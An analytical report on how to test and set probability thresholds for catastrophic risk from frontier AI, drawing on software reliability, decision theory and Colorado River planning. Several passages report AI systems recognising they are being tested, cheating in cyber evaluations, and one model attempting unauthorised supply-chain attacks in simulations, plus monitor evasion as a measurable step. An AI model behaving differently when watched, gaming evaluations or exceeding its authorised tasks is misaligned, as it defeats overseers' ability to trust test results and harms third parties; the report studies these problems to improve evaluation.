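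The boundary is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. A limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Higher confidence requires more trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) notes that 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but that 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600.

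If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each release of a model, then each release is one trial, and no company will release 30,000 frontier models. Testers can run far more than 30,000 tasks, but the same limit applied to each task is much weaker. If users give a model a billion tasks and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, about 100,000 tasks will fail. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1 in 10,000, the chance per task would have to be below 1 in 10 trillion. Supporting that would take 30 trillion tests without a serious failure.

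### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

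They also examined whether fixing bugs offered a shortcut. The failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

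Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The observer should then give the program a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion more, the observer has to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or start out with a strong belief that it is reliable.

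A developer's good record supports only limited confidence in its next product. If all *n* of its earlier products met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it. For ten products this is 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the earlier ones.

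Littlewood and Strigini thought that very low limits could be meaningful. A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours gives about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement. But nobody could show that complex software met it, and aviation regulators instead judged software by how carefully engineers had developed it. In the terms used for AI thresholds, the limit could guide design even though no independent assessor could check whether software met it.

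Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but pointed out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results is correct. The lowest probability that anyone can verify depends on the system and on what people can learn about it, and they rejected the common reading of their earlier paper as setting one fixed limit.

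### Why AI tests are weaker evidence

The rule of three requires independent trials, but tests of AI models usually come in groups of similar tests. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, the 30,000 runs count as only about 300 independent trials, which support an upper limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

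The trials also have to be representative of real use. This is hard for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new things to do with it and some are looking for weaknesses. If one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of 30,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 97 per cent chance of finding no such prompt. An attacker does not choose prompts at random, and can share one that works.

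Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an AI agent in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, 30,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 3,000 tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

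A low score on a capability test may also reflect how testers ran the test rather than the model's ability. AISI has found that giving an agent more computing power changes its measured capability. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

Even a sound result may not apply to the next model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

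By the rule of three, a dozen failed attempts would show only that Sol's success rate was probably below about a quarter. They would put no upper bound on its successor's success rate. Forecasting from the trend is also risky. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months. Newer models then beat the projections (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

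### When the argument is wrong

Since tests can't reach very low probabilities, anyone who claims one has to rely on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

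A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the report is right. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, but the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is wrong and a catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Adding the 1 in a billion barely changes this, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1 in a million.

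Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

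Their main case is a dispute about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

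Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a mistake in the safety argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected argument put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Experts had missed the mistake, but correcting it lowered the estimate, so a flawed argument does not always understate the risk.

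Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would create dangerous black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts could handle such risks, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify that figure. But Mangano and a colleague had built their written case in layers, so an error in one layer would not invalidate the others. They argued that any black holes would evaporate; that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge; and that if they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

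One objection to Ord and colleagues is that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. They answer that an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any significant mistake will raise it. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out.

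The weakest point is P(*X*|not *A*), which is usually a guess. If the chance of catastrophe given an error were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the worked example would be only about 2 in a billion. Many physicists would say that without the exotic theories, there was no reason to expect a disaster. Frontier AI is different because many experts consider a catastrophe a real possibility.

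In the invented example, a developer might have an argument that its model carries no risk. If the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the pessimistic expert's estimate of 1 in 100 would be right in that case, the risk is 1 in 10,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would then leave no room for any other source of risk. The real chance of error may be higher than 1 in 100. Anthropic had to correct one of its February risk ratings because some of the filters it relied on had not been running.

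Long safety cases make such confidence harder to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold, so a reader must be 99.3 per cent confident in each part to be 95 per cent confident in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim could support higher confidence, and the black hole case was built this way.

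### A bound for people who are not certain

Bishop and colleagues worked out what someone can safely claim when they are confident, but not certain, that a system is reliable. The question arose over Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its safety software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so the regulators accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000. Some of them seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure, they could be practically certain of 1 in 1,000.

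Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is at most *y*. The remaining doubt is *x*. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the probability of failure is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The smallest probability an expert can guarantee depends on their confidence in the claim as well as the claimed probability. An expert who is 99 per cent sure that a release has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe can guarantee only that the chance is below about 1 in 100. An expert who claims a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 needs to be 99.91 per cent confident in that claim to guarantee 1 in 1,000.

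This bound is very cautious because it assumes that a system that breaks the claim will fail every time. A few clean trials rule that out. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that the probability is below 1 in 2,000, the bound starts at about 1 in 95 and improves to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 clean trials. Further trials bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below, unless the expert also thinks the system might have no faults. For AI, the trials would again have to be representative, and past releases are trials of different models.

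### Heavy tails

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe does not limit its severity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that severity can matter more than probability. People with limited data are unsure how widely outcomes can vary. Allowing for this uncertainty turns a bell curve into a distribution with a "heavy tail", in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

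Weitzman combined such a tail with the common economic assumption that each further loss of consumption hurts more, and that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected value of protecting future consumption becomes infinite. This result, which he called the "dismal theorem", seems to imply that society should sacrifice almost everything to avoid even a remote catastrophe.

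The economist William Nordhaus objected that people do not act as if they would pay any amount to avoid a tiny risk of ruin. Robert Pindyck, another economist, showed that the infinity disappears if there is a limit to how much a loss can hurt, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman himself took the infinity not literally but as a sign that the answer depends on assumptions about extreme outcomes that data cannot settle.

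The critics are right about the infinity, but Weitzman's broader point still holds when the loss is capped. Suppose a catastrophe kills at least 1,000 people and at most 8 billion. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times rarer, the average toll is about 17,000. If it takes a hundredfold increase to make an event ten times rarer, the average is about 5.7 million. If the probability of a catastrophe is limited to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths at that limit is about 2 in the first case and 570 in the second. Nobody has the data to tell which pattern AI catastrophes would follow.

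### What tests can still establish

Tests can support modest upper bounds on the probability of a catastrophe. If every route to a particular catastrophe includes a step that testers can observe, such as a model evading its monitor, the catastrophe cannot be more likely than that step. If a model completed 3,000 independent, representative tasks without evading its monitor, testers could conclude with about 95% confidence that the chance of evasion is below 1 in 1,000 per task. Monitoring after release covers real tasks and far more of them, but the public is already exposed by then.

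Comparing two models takes less evidence than estimating the probability that one will fail. If a test misses half of all failures in both models, it still shows which one fails more. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports giving two OpenAI models the same hacking challenges. Success on the easy ones rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any at the highest level. These results are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more capable, but they do not give the probability of an attack.

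However, a comparison may not carry over to other tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and praised it for "respecting task boundaries". Yet AISI found in its own simulations that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra may behave better in general but worse in that situation. Alternatively, it may only look better because it has learned to recognise OpenAI's tests more often.

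Showing that a model exceeds a risk limit is much easier than showing that it meets one. It takes 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets a limit of one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. But a single failure in the first 500 trials is enough to reject that limit with the same confidence, because a model within it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing so soon. If a developer ran 50,000 independent simulated tasks, a model within the limit would fail at most five times on average. Thirty failures would show beyond reasonable doubt that the model exceeds the limit, unless most of them were false alarms or the tasks were much harder than real ones.

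## Comparing a range of probabilities with a limit

Evidence about a rare catastrophe usually supports a range of probabilities rather than one value. In the invented example, a release brings 1 unit of benefit, a catastrophe causes 1,000 units of harm, and the experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose the company adopts the break-even probability, 1 in 1,000, as its limit. Some estimates are below the limit and others are above it, so the company needs a further rule to decide whether the model passes. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, which give different answers.

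### Sets of probabilities

An *imprecise probability* represents a belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. An event's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. For the catastrophe in the example, these are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

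The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is one of the theory's foundations, connected these bounds to betting prices. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, by the decision theorist Brian Hill (2018), gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay up to $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, and might sell such a ticket for $800,000 or more. Between those prices they would neither buy nor sell, whereas the betting view assumes a single price at which a person would do both. Hill points out that people who set their prices by a set of probabilities still never accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money, which is the inconsistency the betting view warns against.

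A range can arise even when every input is exact. For any two events *X* and *Y*,

max(0, P(*X*) + P(*Y*) − 1) ≤ P(*X* and *Y*) ≤ min(P(*X*), P(*Y*)).

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 1 in 100, and if they never do, it is zero. A developer who doesn't know how the failures are related can justify only the range from 0 to 1 in 100. By assuming independence, the developer would appear to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 without any evidence that the risk is that low.

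The set can also contain information that the range leaves out. Suppose every expert thinks a second model is twice as dangerous as the first. Its range is then 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50, which covers almost all of the first model's range. The two ranges do not show which model is safer, even though every expert thinks the first one is.

### When the range includes the limit

The simplest rule has three possible results. If the upper probability is below the limit, the model passes. If the lower probability is above the limit, the model fails. Otherwise, the comparison alone is not enough to pass or fail the model. In the example, the model would pass a limit of 1 in 50 and fail a limit of 1 in a million, but with any limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 it would do neither.

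When the limit is the break-even probability, this rule amounts to requiring that one option be better under every probability in the set. Releasing the model has an expected value of 1 − 1,000*p* units, which is 0.99 at the lower probability and −9 at the upper one. Withholding it is worth 0. Neither option meets the requirement, yet the company has to choose one.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for a cautious rule, which picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities is highest. A release is worth −9 at worst and withholding is worth 0, so under this rule the company should withhold the model. Minimax regret gives the same answer here, because a mistaken release would lose up to 9 units and a mistaken refusal would forgo at most 0.99.

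This rule is milder than maximin, which ranks options by their worst *outcome* instead of their worst *expectation*. The worst outcome of a release is a net loss of 999 units, so maximin would forbid any release that could end in catastrophe, however unlikely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule permits a release once the upper probability falls below 1 in 1,000. It also accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, because in each pair the bet with known odds has the higher worst expectation.

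The drawback is that the most pessimistic member of the committee determines the decision. If 99 experts put the probability at 1 in 100,000 and one put it at 1 in 100, the company would still have to withhold the model.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this rule with unanimity. It calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst-case expected utility is at least as high. In the example, withholding the model is subjectively rational, but neither choice is objectively rational. This distinction is useful for thresholds because it separates a model that has failed a limit from one that nobody has yet shown to pass. A company might withhold both, but only the second could pass on better evidence without changes to the model.

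A less cautious approach, the Hurwicz rule, takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values. If the worst case has weight *w*, a release is worth 0.99(1 − *w*) − 9*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below about 0.099. A company that gives the worst case a weight of a tenth or more should therefore withhold the model. In a choice this simple, picking a weight is equivalent to picking a single probability from the range. For example, a weight of one half has the same effect as a probability of about 1 in 200.

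*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a more permissive rule proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi. An option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set, subject to further conditions that depend on the chooser's values. Without those conditions, both options are acceptable, because the optimistic expert's figure justifies releasing the model and the pessimistic expert's figure justifies withholding it. A limit applied in this way would change what the company does only if even the most optimistic expert put the risk above it.

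In practice, these rules differ in who has to produce more evidence. The worst-case rule requires a developer to bring the upper probability below the limit before releasing a model, while Levi's rule allows the release unless a critic can bring the lower probability above the limit.

### Median or mean

Many assessors avoid these rules by reducing the range to one number, so the result of the comparison depends on which number they pick. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) found that many established risk assessment methods either leave uncertainty implicit or reduce it to single probability estimates, which show neither the possible range nor the assumptions behind it.

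Suppose the company spreads its belief evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so that the probability is as likely to lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Two-thirds of its belief then falls below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The table compares this with an even spread on an ordinary scale.

| Statistic | Even on a logarithmic scale | Even on an ordinary scale |
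|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0003 (passes) | 0.0050 (fails) |
| Mean | 0.0014 (fails) | 0.0050 (fails) |
| 95th percentile | 0.0071 (fails) | 0.0095 (fails) |
| Upper bound | 0.01 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |

On the logarithmic scale, the median is below the limit and the mean is above it, although both describe the same belief. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify which statistic it limits. "At most 1 in 1,000" could mean that the risk is probably below that level, below it on average, or almost certainly below it.

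As with the ransomware model, anyone who wants to limit expected losses should use the mean. If 10,000 releases had true risks that followed the logarithmic spread, about 14 would end in catastrophe. This matches the estimate from the mean, whereas an estimate from the median would be about three, and the most allowed under the limit is ten. Using the mean, the expected value of a release is about −0.45 units, so the company should withhold the model even though it thinks the risk is probably below break-even.

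The median also doesn't reflect how worried a minority is. If four experts say 1 in 10,000 and a fifth says 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 50. If someone thinks the fifth expert is not credible, it would be better to exclude that expert and say why than to use the median to discount the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures for an AI catastrophe are also medians, so they may be well below the mean forecast.

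However, an average requires a reason for spreading belief one way rather than another, and nothing in the experts' range favours the logarithmic scale over the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in climate science, where the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. An even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other, so an analyst who claims to know nothing about either cannot spread belief evenly over both. Averaging also reduces the set to a single probability, so an assessor who acts on the mean has given up imprecise probabilities.

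### Caution that depends on the evidence and the stakes

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) offers a compromise between the worst-case rule, which ignores how plausible each probability is, and the mean, which ignores how much the plausible values differ. A company using this model first calculates the expected value of a release under each probability in the set. It then adjusts these values so that bad ones count more heavily, and averages the results, weighting each by how plausible it finds the corresponding probability.

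Suppose the company is 95 per cent sure that the optimistic expert is right and 5 per cent sure that the pessimistic one is. The ordinary average is 0.95 × 0.99 − 0.05 × 9, or about 0.49, so the company should release the model. If it counts expected losses three times as heavily, the result is 0.94 − 1.35, or about −0.41, so it should not release the model. The more averse the company is to ambiguity, the closer its decision rule is to the worst-case rule.

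Hill asks why a company that can assign these weights does not use them to calculate one probability, about 1 in 2,000, and act on that. A 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance works out to a 10 per cent chance, so treating the two differently looks like an arithmetic mistake. Massimo Marinacci, one of the model's creators, has defended treating them differently by distinguishing randomness in the world from ignorance about how the world works. People may reasonably dislike the ignorance more. Frontier AI poses a more basic difficulty, because under Knightian uncertainty nobody has a good basis for the 95 and 5 per cent weights.

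Hill's own proposal, which doesn't need such weights, follows the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief requires to play a role in the decision. An assessor provides several nested sets of probabilities instead of one. The wider the set, the fewer judgements it represents and the more confidence the assessor has in them. In Hill's comparison, the narrowest set might cover the views of leading scientists, the next those of all professors, and the widest those of the whole scientific community.

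Suppose the assessors' narrow range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and their wide range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If the unit of benefit is $1,000, a catastrophe costs $1 million. The company might accept the narrow range for a decision of this size, and could then release the model, since the whole range is below 1 in 1,000. If the unit is $1 billion, a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. The company should require much more confidence, use the wide range and, if it follows the worst-case rule, withhold the model. The break-even probability is the same in both cases because the ratio of benefit to loss is the same, but the company needs more evidence in the second case before it can treat the risk as lower than that.

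This matches how people often behave. Someone might bet $1 on a hunch but want better evidence before betting a house on it. For thresholds, the idea means that a limit on catastrophic risk should come with a required level of confidence that rises with the size of the possible catastrophe.

Climate scientists already report probabilities together with their confidence in them. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It considers a value between 2.5 and 4°C "likely" (at least a 66 per cent chance) with high confidence, and a value below 5°C "very likely" (at least a 90 per cent chance) with only medium confidence. It bases its confidence on the quantity, quality and consistency of the evidence and on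 how much experts agree. Anthropic's February rating came close to this format by reporting risk and uncertainty separately.

### The case for one precise number

On the betting view, people cannot avoid precise probabilities, because every decision implies odds. Releasing the model implies an estimated risk below 1 in 1,000, and withholding it implies an estimate above that. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, advises people facing climate uncertainty to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

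A single decision, though, shows only on which side of 1 in 1,000 the company acted, not what probability it believed or whether it had a good reason. Being undecided is also different from being indifferent. If the company were exactly indifferent, a slightly larger benefit would make it release the model. If it were undecided, raising the benefit from 1 to 1.1 units would leave the value of a release anywhere from −8.9 to 1.09, and the experts would still disagree about what to do.

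Elga offers a stronger argument. Suppose a person who cares only about money thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. They know that they will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet has a positive expected value under some probabilities and a negative one under others, so a permissive rule such as Levi's allows the person to refuse both. But accepting both would earn $5 whether or not it rains. Someone with a precise probability never makes this mistake. They accept bet A if they think the chance of rain is below 60 per cent and bet B if they think it is above 40 per cent, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

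Elga considers several ways to avoid the problem. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent, but then evidence too vague to justify an exact probability would have to justify exact betting odds. Another is to refuse bet A and resolve to accept bet B. Elga replies that bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat bet B differently in the two cases.

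Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument does not defeat the worst-case rule for sets of probabilities. A person who follows that rule and thinks ahead will see that after accepting bet A, they would also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. If they refused bet A, they would refuse bet B too and earn nothing, so they accept both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A regulator can also avoid refusing a guaranteed gain by judging related decisions together instead of one at a time.

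Even if Elga is right that rational people must hold precise probabilities, two rational people could still hold different ones, as Savage's axioms also allow. The regulator would still have a range, so Elga's requirement would not settle whether a model meets a limit.

Another objection is that new information can make a range wider. The philosopher Roger White imagined a fair coin and a statement an observer knows nothing about. Someone writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Since the observer has no idea which, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial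 had landed facing up.

White finds this absurd, because the observer knew beforehand that either result would widen the range. Defenders reply that each member of the imaginary committee has updated correctly. The members disagreed about the statement from the start, so they draw different conclusions from the toss. New evidence can reasonably increase uncertainty in practice too, as the test accidents did for Anthropic's misalignment rating.

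The widening could still discourage developers from testing. For someone with a precise probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Elga notes that the worst-case rule, by contrast, sometimes requires people to pay to *avoid* relevant information. A developer whose upper probability was just below the limit might similarly prefer not to run a test whose results would be hard to interpret. A regulator that limits the upper probability should therefore decide which tests developers must run.

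A range can also be so wide that evidence cannot change it. Suppose a test result is twenty times as likely if the release will not cause a catastrophe as if it will. The range in the example, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, would fall to between about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 2,000, so the model would pass. But a range of 0 to 1 would stay the same, because the result would not change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this consequence, but noted that ranges only slightly narrower can lead to reasonable conclusions. Assessors therefore have to rule out some extreme probabilities before testing can help them.

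### Who may choose the bounds

Evidence alone rarely determines where a range should end. Hill considers an urn from which someone has drawn a ball a million times, replacing it each time. Half of the draws were black. Strictly, this rules out only an urn with no black balls or no white ones. Every other proportion is possible, however unlikely, so an assessor has to decide which ones to leave out of the range.

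The same choice arises in testing, where 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that a system meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trials at 95 per cent confidence, but not at 99 per cent.

A reported range can reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. If a developer reports an upper probability of 1 in 2,000 where others report 1 in 100, it may have better evidence, or it may be more willing to ignore unlikely possibilities. Hill proposes that experts provide a range for each level of confidence and policymakers decide how much confidence the decision requires. This fits Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators should ideally set the limit, since choosing the required confidence is also a value judgement.

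The choice of experts needs similar protection. Under a limit on the upper probability, a developer could pass by leaving out the most pessimistic expert, and an opponent could block a release by adding a more pessimistic one. Under a limit on the mean, a developer could also pass by adding an optimistic expert. If that expert extended the bottom of the range in the example from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the company again spread its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean would fall from 0.0014 to about 0.0009. The model would then pass, although nobody had given any reason to doubt the most pessimistic expert. Whoever runs the assessment should therefore choose the panel, the confidence level and the statistic before seeing the estimates.

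Scoring experts' forecasts cannot fully replace these precautions. When forecasters give precise probabilities, some scoring rules reward them most, on average, for reporting what they really believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no rule with a single numerical score can do this for imprecise probabilities. An answer of "between 0 and 1" is always correct but useless, and how much to reward a narrower answer is partly a value judgement.

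Kutej and Rass point out that analysts who do not know all the relevant outcomes or mechanisms cannot meaningfully specify even a plausible range. This unawareness limits any panel, because the true risk could be higher than its most pessimistic estimate.

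## Robust decision-making and capability triggers

Every rule for comparing a range of probabilities with a limit requires someone to choose the range first. Robust decision-making starts instead with the candidate policies. Analysts look for the conditions in which each policy would fail before they judge how plausible those conditions are. AI companies' capability thresholds resemble one part of this method, in which planners decide in advance what they will do if a warning sign appears.

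### How the method works

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book from the American research organisation RAND, set out the method for long-term problems such as sustainable development. Analysts using it look for present actions that would have acceptable results in many different futures, rather than trying to predict what the future will bring.

1. *List the policies.* Analysts and the people affected agree on the options, the uncertain factors and what would count as an acceptable result.
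2. *Simulate them.* A computer model runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of assumptions, and none of them has a probability.
3. *Measure regret.* In each future, the regret of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy for that future.
4. *Find the failures.* A search program looks for simple conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
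5. *Revise.* Analysts change the policy to cope with those conditions, add new futures and run the simulation again.

The revised policy is often an *adaptive plan*, which planners adjust as conditions change. They choose *signposts* to monitor, such as the water level in a reservoir, and *triggers*, the values at which they will act. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) warns that relying on predictions can be "counter-productive and sometimes dangerous" when the world is changing fast. RDM therefore uses computers to test decisions rather than to improve forecasts.

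### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. A drought began in 2000, and by August 2026 the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, had fallen to their lowest levels on record, according to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026). The river's future flows involve Knightian uncertainty, because scientists do not agree on how to assign probabilities to them. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the reservoirs, calls this "deep uncertainty".

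The Bureau first used robust decision-making in a 2012 study with RAND, which covered 23,508 futures. It later compared six plans for the period after 2026 across 400 futures, using a related approach. In its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau explains that earlier probability-based projections had understated the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought.

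One test was whether Lake Powell would always stay above 3,500 feet, which is 10 feet above the level where its dam can no longer generate power. Another was whether Lake Mead would always stay above 975 feet, which is 25 feet above the level where its dam can no longer do so. The table shows the share of futures in which each plan passed each test between 2027 and 2039. The last column gives the average flow, in millions of acre-feet a year, at or below which Lake Powell would probably fail its test by 2036. An acre-foot is the amount of water that would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.

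| Plan | Lake Powell passes | Lake Mead passes | Flow at which Lake Powell fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic coordination | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply driven (cuts by legal priority) | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Preferred plan, as modelled | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced coordination | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum flexibility | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

The last column is the most useful for a decision because people can compare it with the river's history. Flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet in the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021. Basic coordination would probably fail if that decade recurred, whereas the preferred plan would probably fail only in a decade about 15 per cent drier.

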